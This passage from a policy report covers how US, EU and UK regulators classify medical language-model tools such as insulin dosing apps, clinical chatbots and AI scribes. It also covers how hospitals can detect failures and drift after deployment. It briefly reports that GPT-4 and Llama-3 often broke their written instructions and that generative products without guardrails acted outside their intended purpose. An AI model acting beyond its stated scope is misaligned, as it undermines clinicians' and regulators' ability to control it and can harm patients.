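The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 or Llama-3 was legally a device, since the researchers tested a use that the makers hadn't claimed. Newer models may also follow written instructions more reliably. The result matters more to a company that sells a decision-support tool and wants to qualify for the exclusion. The instructions failed most often in emergencies, where the FDA is least willing to leave software unregulated. The company would need stronger controls, such as separate software that blocks urgent questions or checks each answer before the doctor sees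 it.

### UpDoc's insulin software

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that talks to patients with type 2 diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take. The company has presented it as the first patient-facing language model to receive FDA clearance, but the public documents describe something more limited.

A clinician first sets up a treatment plan in a web portal, choosing the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking to the "UpDoc Agent". A separate part of the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. By default, it can change the dose by at most 20% at a time, so the next dose for a patient on 20 units would be between 16 and 24 units. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't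 cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc received 510(k) clearance with d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator, as its predicate. The clearance letter and company summary published by the FDA (2025) give UpDoc's common name as "Drug dose calculator". The agency received the submission on 29 September and cleared it 85 days later. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". UpDoc did supply software and cybersecurity documentation, and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

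This is reasonable evidence for a calculator. If the clinician sets the rules and the arithmetic is fixed, ordinary software testing can show that the same inputs always give the correct dose. A clinical trial would then mostly test the clinician's plan.

If a patient tells the software that her glucose is 115 and it records 150, the calculator will apply the right rule to the wrong number. The cap on dose changes limits the harm from one such error, and the usability tests may have caught some of these errors. But neither document reports how often the agent records spoken readings or symptoms correctly, and neither mentions a language model.

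The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. Data that arrive by a new route must match manually entered values exactly. The plan also allows the company to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin to the app and the patient instructions without another FDA review. Translations of fixed text are easy to check, but if the company also offered spoken conversation in those languages, it would need to test whether the agent interpreted numbers and symptoms as accurately as it does in English.

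The company's claim appears to conflict with the government's position. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative-AI-enabled device. The two statements could both be true if UpDoc uses a language model to hold the conversation and the FDA counts only the calculator behind it as the device. But the FDA's definition also covers devices whose function depends on a generative model, and collecting the data is part of UpDoc's function. Either way, the clearance isn't a precedent for letting a language model choose a dose.

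### Foundation models with narrow outputs

In September 2026, the FDA also cleared a chest X-ray tool that DeepHealth, a medical imaging company, built on a foundation model. The model's broad training may improve the tool's accuracy or make it cheaper to develop, but the tool's output is narrow and users don't get an open text box. DeepHealth can therefore test it much as it would any other imaging software. This means a device can contain a foundation model without raising most of the problems of testing free text.

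Software that looks at an X-ray and writes the report can't use the decision-support exclusion or the FDA's new policy on summaries of a radiologist's findings, because it analyses an image. It also raises several validation problems. It can describe any part of the image, add a finding that isn't there or leave one out, and two good radiologists might word the same report differently.

Several companies are working towards authorisation for tools of this kind. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has granted breakthrough designation to features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, made separately by Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. Modella AI received another designation for a tool that analyses pathology images and clinical data. Breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with FDA reviewers and priority review, but doesn't authorise it to sell the device.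 The first report-drafting tool may have no suitable predicate and need De Novo classification instead. If so, the special controls the FDA writes for it will determine what evidence later makers of such tools must provide.

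## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom draw the line?

In the European Union and Great Britain, as in the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Neither has a statutory exclusion like the American one for software that advises clinicians, so a tool that suggests diagnoses to a doctor is normally a device in both. They differ in who must check the evidence before sale and in how they treat a tool that only summarises.

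### Rule 11 and the notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has four risk classes. Its Rule 11 classifies software mainly by the harm that a decision based on the software's output could cause.

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing diagnostic or treatment decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Informing such decisions where the worst outcome is a serious decline in health or an operation | IIb |
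| Informing other diagnostic or treatment decisions | IIa |
| Monitoring the body | IIa, or IIb for vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger |
| Any other medical purpose | I |

RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* explains that the rule considers both how much the decision depends on the software's information and how serious the patient's condition is. If a product has several uses, the most dangerous one determines its class. Greenlight Guru's *Explaining MDCG 2019-11* concludes that nearly all medical software will be at least class IIa.

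The step from class I to class IIa matters most, because makers of ordinary class I software certify it themselves, while from class IIa upwards a notified body must check the product before the maker can add the CE mark and sell it. Notified bodies were scarce when the regulation took effect, which delayed certification. The European Commission counted 51 in its proposal to reform the device rules.

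The notified body's checks include the maker's clinical evaluation, which assesses all the clinical data on whether the device is safe and does what the maker claims. The data can come from the maker's own studies or from published research, including research on an equivalent device. The maker must keep the evaluation up to date after the device goes on sale. European guidance on software still sets out essentially the same three kinds of evidence as the guidance that the FDA withdrew in January 2026.

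EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a hospital considering a class IIb language model may have to ask the maker for the model's results.

### When a chatbot becomes a device

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) advises software companies that their product's regulatory status depends almost entirely on what they claim it does, rather than on how it works. It explains MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), a legally non-binding document that representatives of the member states endorsed and revised in June 2025.

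The manufacturer's claim about a product's purpose can appear on the label, in the instructions, in advertising or in the clinical evaluation. A chatbot sold for answering questions on any subject is therefore not a device, even if a doctor uses it to choose a drug. If another company puts the same model into a product for choosing drugs, that product is a device. Chatbot makers can stay outside device law mainly through what they claim, as they do in the United States.

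The maker of the chatbot Prof. Valmed did claim a medical purpose for it. The chatbot gives health professionals recommendations on diagnosis and treatment. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, it uses a language model to search a database of validated medical sources and gives references with its answers. VDE (2025), a German technology association whose experts worked with the company, announced in April 2025 that a notified body had certified the chatbot in class IIb. VDE described it as the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support to reach that class.

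This design makes the product easier to test than a bare model because the maker controls the database and a tester can check whether the cited source supports the answer. But doctors can still ask about many diseases in any wording, so it remains difficult to test all the possible questions. The certificate shows that a notified body accepted the maker's evidence, but not how often the answers are wrong or whether doctors make better decisions with the tool.

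The class is also debatable. Some treatment decisions can kill a patient if they are wrong, and a strict reading of Rule 11 would put a tool that informs such decisions in class III. The notified body may have accepted that the doctor's own judgement and the references reduce the risk, or the detailed intended purpose may exclude the most dangerous uses.

Some makers have also sought certification for documentation tools. Tandem Health's *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* announces a class IIa certificate for an AI scribe. The company's coding assistant also has a class IIa certificate, and Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* describes it as only the second product based on a language model to reach class II. These certificates show that independent review of such products is feasible, but they don't prove that every scribe sold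 in the EU needs a certificate, because another company may claim a different purpose for its product.

### Two more layers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use the models. Makers must document their models, publish a summary of the training content, and give firms that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks to society. None of these duties requires a maker to show that its model summarises a health record correctly.

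The other layer covers high-risk AI systems, which include any AI device that a notified body has to review. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) links this review to class IIa and above. Makers of these devices will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, in addition to those of device law.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The delay is meant to allow time for the necessary standards and support measures, according to a European Parliament summary that lists the new dates.

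| Duties | Original start | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Apply now |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement doesn't affect device law, so a product like Prof. Valmed still needs its certificate. Some of the later duties may also shrink. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements where they overlap with the rules for products such as medical devices.

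In late 2025, the Commission also proposed changes to the device regulations. The proposal would put some software in lower classes and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree before it becomes law. OpenRegulatory's guide, published in August 2026, still describes the existing Rule 11.

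### Who answers for a borrowed model?

Suppose a company sells hospitals a diagnostic assistant built on another firm's foundation model. Under EU device law, the company that sells the assistant under its own name is responsible for the whole product, including mistakes that come from the model. It must produce the clinical evaluation and monitor the assistant after sale. The model's supplier must give that company information under the AI Act, but doesn't become the device's manufacturer.

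This gives patients and regulators one company to hold to account, but that company may know little about the part most likely to fail. If the supplier updates the model, the company must check whether the assistant still performs as certified, and a significant change needs the notified body's approval. The company would need advance notice of changes and continued access to the old version during testing.

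Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, anyone who gives a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes responsible for it as its provider. Once those rules apply, this could include a hospital that writes its own instructions for a general-purpose model and offers the result to staff as a diagnostic tool. Device law already sets separate conditions for devices that hospitals make for their own use.

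### Scribes and summaries in Britain

Great Britain still classifies medical devices by rules from an older EU directive, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The British regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under the older rules, software that allows "direct diagnosis" is usually class IIa and needs outside certification. Most other medical software is class I, and its maker declares compliance itself.

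The MHRA interprets "direct diagnosis" broadly, to include software that provides decisive information for a diagnosis and software whose maker claims it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks. A tool that recommends treatment for a condition the doctor has already diagnosed is less clearly covered, so it might be class I in Britain but at least class IIa in the EU.

Official advice on AI scribes has changed. Under earlier NHS guidance, using generative AI for summarising could make a scribe a medical device, according to Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*. In October 2025, suppliers needed class I status to join NHS England's register of scribe suppliers, according to AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports that a search in November 2025 found 118 AI scribes marketed to UK clinicians, only nine of which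 explicitly claimed to be class I devices.

The MHRA set out a different position on 29 July 2026. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, including these:

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summary of a consultation | No |
| Suggested clinical codes for conditions that someone named in the consultation | No |
| Discharge summary that draws on the patient's record | No |
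| Summary with optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses, follow-up or treatment | Yes |
| Plain summary whose maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Agent that decides which tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's approval | Yes |

In each example that isn't a device, a clinician reviews the output, and the maker doesn't intend the tool to add its own recommendations.

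The plain summary's regulatory status changes when its maker changes the advertising, even though the software is identical. This makes some sense, because a doctor who believes a summary guides diagnosis may rely on it more. But a summary that omits an allergy is just as dangerous when its advertising is modest.

The loss of protection is limited because class I status never required an outside body to check a scribe's accuracy. It did make the maker legally responsible for monitoring the product and reporting serious incidents to the MHRA, and device law doesn't impose those duties on the maker of a scribe that isn't a device.

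The MHRA is stricter about disclaimers. A maker can't avoid device law by stating that a product is "not for diagnosis" if its website or sales presentations imply otherwise. An occasional unrequested diagnosis from a language model doesn't by itself give the product a new intended purpose, but the MHRA expects makers to design the product to stay within its stated purpose, and it regards warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk. Written instructions to the model may not be enough either, since GPT-4 and Llama-3 often broke theirs in Weissman and colleagues' experiment.

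### What the NHS asks of scribes that aren't devices

NHS safety standards still apply to these products. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says suppliers must complete a clinical safety assessment under the DCB0129 standard. The hospital or practice must produce its own safety case and hazard log under a companion standard, DCB0160. Staff must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it.

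NHS England also tells organisations to audit notes and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the supplier. Pilots can last up to four months and don't exempt the supplier from the rules. NHS England warns that users may be able to make a scribe act outside its intended purpose by typing an instruction, perhaps without meaning to.

Much of the checking depends on the buyer. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's register, and NHS England checks only that they have completed the requirements. It doesn't endorse any product. If a patient is harmed and the supplier doesn't accept full responsibility, the NHS trust (the organisation that runs the hospital) or the GP practice may be liable. A large trust may have the staff to audit hundreds of notes, but a small practice probably doesn't.

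England's health safety investigators opened an investigation into the technology around the time the new guidance appeared, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

### The AI Airlock

The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which it works with companies to find out how current rules apply to their products. Two of the pilot projects used language models. Automedica's SmartGuideline supports clinical decisions with a model that retrieves source material before it answers. MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) presents this retrieval step as a possible way round regulators' concerns about language models. The other project, from Philips, drafts the "impression", the concluding part of a radiology report. MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* explains that the regulator wanted to assess whether invented patient cases could supply variety that is hard to find in real data.

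The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including an AI note-taking tool, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). A main finding was that generative products without guardrails began to perform functions outside their intended purpose. This is awkward for both British and EU law, because a maker can accurately describe a narrow purpose and still sell software that does more.

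The second phase also considered updates. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes work on an NHS England language-model tool to explore how to improve such a product quickly while keeping patients safe. The programme concluded that changes a maker plans in advance should have to pass tests that reflect what matters clinically. For a discharge summariser, for example, a limit on missed allergies would be more useful than a minimum similarity to a reference text.

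The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the participating companies and teams carried out all the testing and analysis themselves. The MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods. The findings are therefore not an independent measure of how well the products work.

### The national commission

In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent commission to recommend new rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its report on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people.

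According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that makers self-declare many AI products as class I, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits. The commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that addresses this weakness. It also wants contracts to specify what the maker and the hospital must each do to control risks, so that frontline staff aren't left with most of the responsibility after a product goes live.

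The commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would have to show that the model performed safely before getting fuller authorisation. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring, public information about the safety of each device, and stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

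The UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October (*Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but this doesn't change the law. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA committed to publishing draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026. It will consult in 2027 on which products count as devices and how to classify them, and a full timetable is due by spring 2027. The MHRA could therefore again move the line it drew in July between summaries and devices.

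### One summariser under each set of rules

The maker of a tool that summarises a patient's record for a hospital doctor could sell it for that purpose alone or add suggestions about what to do next.

| Version | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Depends on the claimed purpose | Not a device |
| Summary with suggested treatment or follow-up | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, possibly class I if it doesn't support diagnosis |
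| Summary with suggested diagnoses | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, probably class IIa |

If a tool notes that a patient's kidney function has fallen and suggests stopping a drug, an EU notified body must review the evidence before the tool goes on sale. In Britain, the maker might be able to argue that the suggestion concerns only treatment and declare the product class I without outside review. If the tool also names the likely cause of the decline, it would probably need outside certification in both the EU and Britain. In the United States, even that version could fall outside device law if it met all four criteria of the decision-support exclusion.

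## Who notices when a deployed model fails or changes?

Under American, European and British rules, most outside checks on a product happen before sale, but hospitals then use it for years. Regulators rely mainly on reports from makers, hospitals and patients to learn about later failures.

### Complaints, reports and recalls

In the US, the reporting process usually starts with a complaint. If a nurse tells the maker of an infusion pump that it stopped working, the maker must record the complaint, investigate it and decide whether the law requires a report to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main rules. A maker must report any death or serious injury linked to its device, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must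 act to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions.

These reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). If reports or the maker's own tests reveal a fault, the maker can recall the device. The maker can often correct faulty software with an update, so a recall doesn't always take the product out of use.

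The system works well for a pump that stops, because the nurse can see the failure, identify the device and note the time. A model that becomes slightly less accurate causes no single failure that anyone can see. If a screener's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, it misses 50 more people in every 1,000 who have the disease. They look like the 100 it would have missed anyway, so a doctor who discovers one has no reason to suspect anything has changed.

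Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a doctor a patient has an 80% chance of a disease, which the patient turns out not to have. The model may still be working correctly, since one in five such patients should be free of the disease. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but only someone with all 100 results can tell. Staff may also ignore a tool they find useless, and if everyone ignores it, no one files a report.

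### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for home use. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Only two described deaths. The patient's spouse had told the maker about each death, and nothing indicated that the device had contributed.

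The number of reports doesn't reliably show how dangerous a device is. Some reports about the glucose monitor described users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that never reached the right staff. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so researchers can't turn the counts into rates. A maker that reports diligently can therefore look worse than one that doesn't.

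None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Location matters especially for AI because a model can work well at one hospital and badly at another.

Even a detailed report may not establish the cause of a failure. In one case, a patient's heart analysis came back negative, but a scan after serious chest pain showed that the result was wrong. The maker reported an injury, then found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes reports about dozens of AI devices, including a heart monitor that allegedly missed abnormal heartbeats. Other reports concern TruDi, a surgical navigation system also the subject of lawsuits. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were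 using the system when something went wrong. That is fair, but it also means the reports can't rule out the device as a cause.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalls are better evidence of a fault, since the maker has accepted that something needs fixing. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Makers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices with 510(k) clearance. Part of that difference may arise because so many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall.

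Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied. Makers had recalled 43 of these by the end of August 2024, half within 458 days of authorisation.

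| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The link became much weaker when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices. At any given time, devices with unclear information were then about 1.4 times as likely to be recalled as devices with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), so the data are compatible with no link.

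Hardware made a bigger difference. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a machine, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this, and 27 of their recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards. Some of the extra risk they found may therefore come from faulty machines rather than inaccurate models.

Event reports also contributed little in Ren and colleagues' data. Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching report in MAUDE. Another seven appeared only in European safety notices, which makers themselves issue, and 22 appeared in neither source. The researchers matched records by device and maker names, so they may have missed some. But makers probably discovered many of these faults through their own tests, or through complaints they didn't have to report.

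*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse events recorded for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other 510(k) devices. These figures can't show whether AI devices are safer or their failures are harder to see.

### Monitoring a narrow model for drift

To detect a gradual decline, someone has to look for it in the results of many patients. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for example because a hospital opens a cancer ward. In concept drift, the same findings come to mean something different, for example because a new treatment greatly reduces the danger to patients with a particular test result.

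Take a hypothetical hospital with 2,000 stays a month, 100 of them with sepsis. Its sepsis model caught 60% of cases when the hospital first tested it. Monitoring then takes four steps:

1. Log the score. The software stores each score with the time, the inputs and the version of the model.
2. Wait for the outcome. Once the month's records are complete, a database query finds the patients who met the hospital's definition of sepsis.
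3. Compare with the baseline. The hospital counts how many of the 100 patients the model flagged in time, and expects about 60.
4. Set an alarm. The count varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. An alarm set two standard errors below the baseline goes off if the model catches 50 patients or fewer.

With this limit, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every three years. If the model's true sensitivity fell to 50%, the hospital would have a 54% chance of noticing in any one month. A smaller fall, to 55%, would take an average of five or six months to notice.

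A small hospital with ten sepsis cases a month would need 18 months on average to notice the fall to 50%, because its alarm could go off only in a month when the model caught two patients or fewer. Several small hospitals could pool their results, but a problem at just one of them would then be harder to see.

The hospital can detect some problems without waiting for patient outcomes. Each day, it can check what share of patients the model flags and how many inputs are missing. These checks quickly reveal a broken data feed or a sudden change in the patients. They can miss concept drift, because the inputs and scores may look normal even when their relationship to patient outcomes has changed.

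Successful treatment can also distort the results. If a model predicts that a patient's heart will stop and staff prevent it, the record shows a false alarm. A useful model can therefore appear to get worse as staff learn to act on its predictions.

Software updates require a new baseline. These updates are common even for narrow models. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received a new software version. But the maker controls these updates, and device law makes it responsible for testing them, sometimes under a change control plan.

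### The same steps for a language model

If the hospital also uses a general-purpose language model to summarise patient records, the first step is still possible because the software can store every summary. A useful log must also include the request, the parts of the record that the model read, the model's version and any changes the doctor made.

The second step fails because there is no outcome to look up. For example, no blood test or diagnosis code would show that a summary left out an allergy. Doctors' edits are an unreliable substitute, since an unedited summary may have no errors or the doctor may not have read it carefully.

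Experts therefore have to judge the summaries, which makes the third step expensive. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. Using the usual formula for comparing two rates, it must review this many summaries before the change and again after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

At ten minutes per item, each check of a single task takes 190 hours. If staff use the model for 50 tasks and the hospital wants the same assurance for each, one round of checks takes 9,500 hours. The sepsis check, by contrast, takes almost no time once someone has written the query.

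The baseline is also valid for only one version of the model, which the supplier may replace without telling the hospital. If this happens halfway through a month, the month's sample mixes summaries from the old and new versions, and a rise from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 2% to 3%. Detecting the smaller rise takes more than three times as many reviews.

The fourth step depends on an alarm leading to action. If the summariser is a device, the maker has to investigate the hospital's complaint and may have to report it. If it isn't, device law doesn't require the maker to keep a complaint file, report a malfunction or recall the product. The hospital can stop using the tool, but other hospitals that use it may never learn why it stopped.

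ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, has run a voluntary, confidential reporting network for medical technology since 1972. In 2026 it extended the network to errors and near misses involving AI, whether or not the tool is a device. ECRI investigates each report and can warn hospitals, makers and regulators. But the network depends on staff recognising errors, and ECRI has no power to make a supplier fix them.

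### Partial remedies

A company or hospital can avoid some unannounced updates by contracting for a dated copy of the model that the supplier agrees not to change, which is called pinning the version. The buyer can then test a new version before switching to it. But old versions eventually become unavailable, as Grok-3 and Grok-4 did for the researchers testing psychiatric triage. Pinning also may not cover other parts of the service, such as the biology filter that Anthropic relaxed on Claude Fable 5.

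Before switching, the buyer can run both versions on a fixed set of stored records. In a hypothetical test with 300 records, the old version produces an acceptable summary for 270 (90%) and the new one for 258 (86%). If the two versions had summarised different records, this drop could easily be due to chance. Because both summarised the same records, the buyer can focus on those where the results differ. The new version fails on 18 records that the old one handled well and succeeds on six where the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

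This method needs far fewer expert reviews than checking fresh summaries, and the experts can decide in advance which facts each summary must contain. The method detects changes in the model but not in the hospital. For example, if doctors adopt a new template for their notes, the stored records won't include it, so someone has to keep adding recent cases.

A hospital can cover that gap by reviewing a random sample of real output each month, plus extra cases from the riskiest tasks. Duke's experience suggests that this works best when reviewers have a specific task.

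Automated checking can cover every summary, but false alarms can hide a real change. Farrow and colleagues' claim-checking method, for example, flagged 55% of answers even before the researchers inserted errors. Suppose a hospital's checker flags 90% of summaries with a serious error and some share of those without one. A doubling of the true error rate would then have this effect:

| Summaries without a serious error that the checker flags | Share of all summaries flagged at a 2% error rate | Share flagged at a 4% error rate |
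|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55.7% | 56.4% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 8.4% |

In the first row, a slight change in the model's writing style could easily outweigh the doubling of errors. The hospital also has to keep the checker and its instructions fixed, because if the checker became more lenient or stricter, as in Fox and colleagues' experiment, the summaries would appear to have changed.

Ordinary software can check some facts more reliably than a second language model. For example, it can compare the allergies in a summary with the coded allergy list. Such checks cover only a small part of the possible errors, but omitting an allergy is among the most dangerous.

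All these methods depend on decisions made before the product goes into use. If the log doesn't record the model's version, nobody can reconstruct it later. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* likewise recommends that monitoring start with the design of the product.

### What hospitals know about their tools

Many hospitals seem not to know how often their AI tools are wrong. ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they thought was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to give national rates. Still, the share who were unsure is a bad sign, since many of the respondents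 would be responsible for investigating such an error.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, wants hospitals to decide in advance who can switch a tool off, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A doctor can ignore one bad summary, but someone also needs the authority to suspend the tool across a ward and to decide when it is safe to use again. If a hospital requires a clinician to look at every output, Schabacker also wants it to audit whether this check works.

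Hospitals will soon get less information from the companies that supply their record software. Since January 2025, US rules have required certified record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, training data, known risks and performance, and how the company will monitor it.

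A new rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that oversees certification of record software, removes this requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes the end of these "model cards" as part of a wider effort to cut the industry's costs. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC backed away from some of its earlier plans but kept this one. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the start date at 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027.

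A model card describes a model at one point in time, so it can't reveal drift. But it gives a hospital the maker's performance figures to compare with its own results, and it describes the patients those figures are based on. A large health system can demand this information in its contract, but a small one may have too little bargaining power or may not know what to ask for.

### Who should do the monitoring?

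On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including devices with generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists the topics, including performance measures, data sources and the signs that should prompt a reassessment. The request proposed no new duties. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA received more than 100 replies and that respondents disagreed about who should do the work.

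AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed universal monitoring requirements. It argued that quality-system rules already require makers to validate their designs and follow up on problems after sale, and that duplicating those rules could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association went further, suggesting that locked models may need no special monitoring because they don't change by themselves.

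AdvaMed's case is reasonable for many low-risk products. The argument about locked models is much weaker, because a locked model can still get worse when its patients, inputs or users change, and complaint-based rules are poor at detecting this kind of failure.

In a later letter to the health department, AdvaMed (2026) accepted that advanced systems such as deep neural networks may deserve closer attention, but said that simpler methods generally fit the existing rules. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, similarly proposes concentrating surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of causing meaningful harm. By either standard, a language model that advises on treatment would be among the first products to monitor.

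Hospitals and doctors wanted more monitoring but thought makers should be responsible for it. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to require monitoring ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. It said hospitals often can't examine how a model works, and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor it. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to be responsible rather than clinicians.

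The association is right that a rural hospital can't run its own monitoring programme, as the example with ten sepsis cases a month suggests. But makers can't do the work alone, because hospitals hold the outcome data. It would probably work for the maker to write and pay for the analysis, and for each hospital to run it on its own records and return the totals.

The hospital association also asked the FDA to leave out decision-support and administrative tools that aren't legally devices, according to 24x7. That would limit the burden on hospitals, but it would also exclude many of the language-model tools they use, including scribes and summarisers. Current systems are least likely to detect errors in these tools.

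Patient advocates raised harms that none of these systems count. Andrea Downing, who leads a patients' rights group called the Light Collective, pointed out that a wrong output can lead to extra appointments, extra tests or distress without causing a reportable injury. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted makers to disclose when they update a model. Disclosure would also help hospitals, which need to know when to set a new baseline.

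The FDA has not settled the dispute. In August, it again asked for views on monitoring after sale, in a discussion paper on generative-AI-enabled devices (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalise its guidance on AI devices over the coming year and draft separate guidance on generative AI. AdvaMed has objected that the draft guidance on AI devices recommends extra monitoring too broadly.

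The FDA is also paying for a monitoring system that doesn't depend on complaints. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the first full results may not appear until 2028. By then, many of the language models that hospitals use today will probably have been replaced.

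## What would a new form of review look like?

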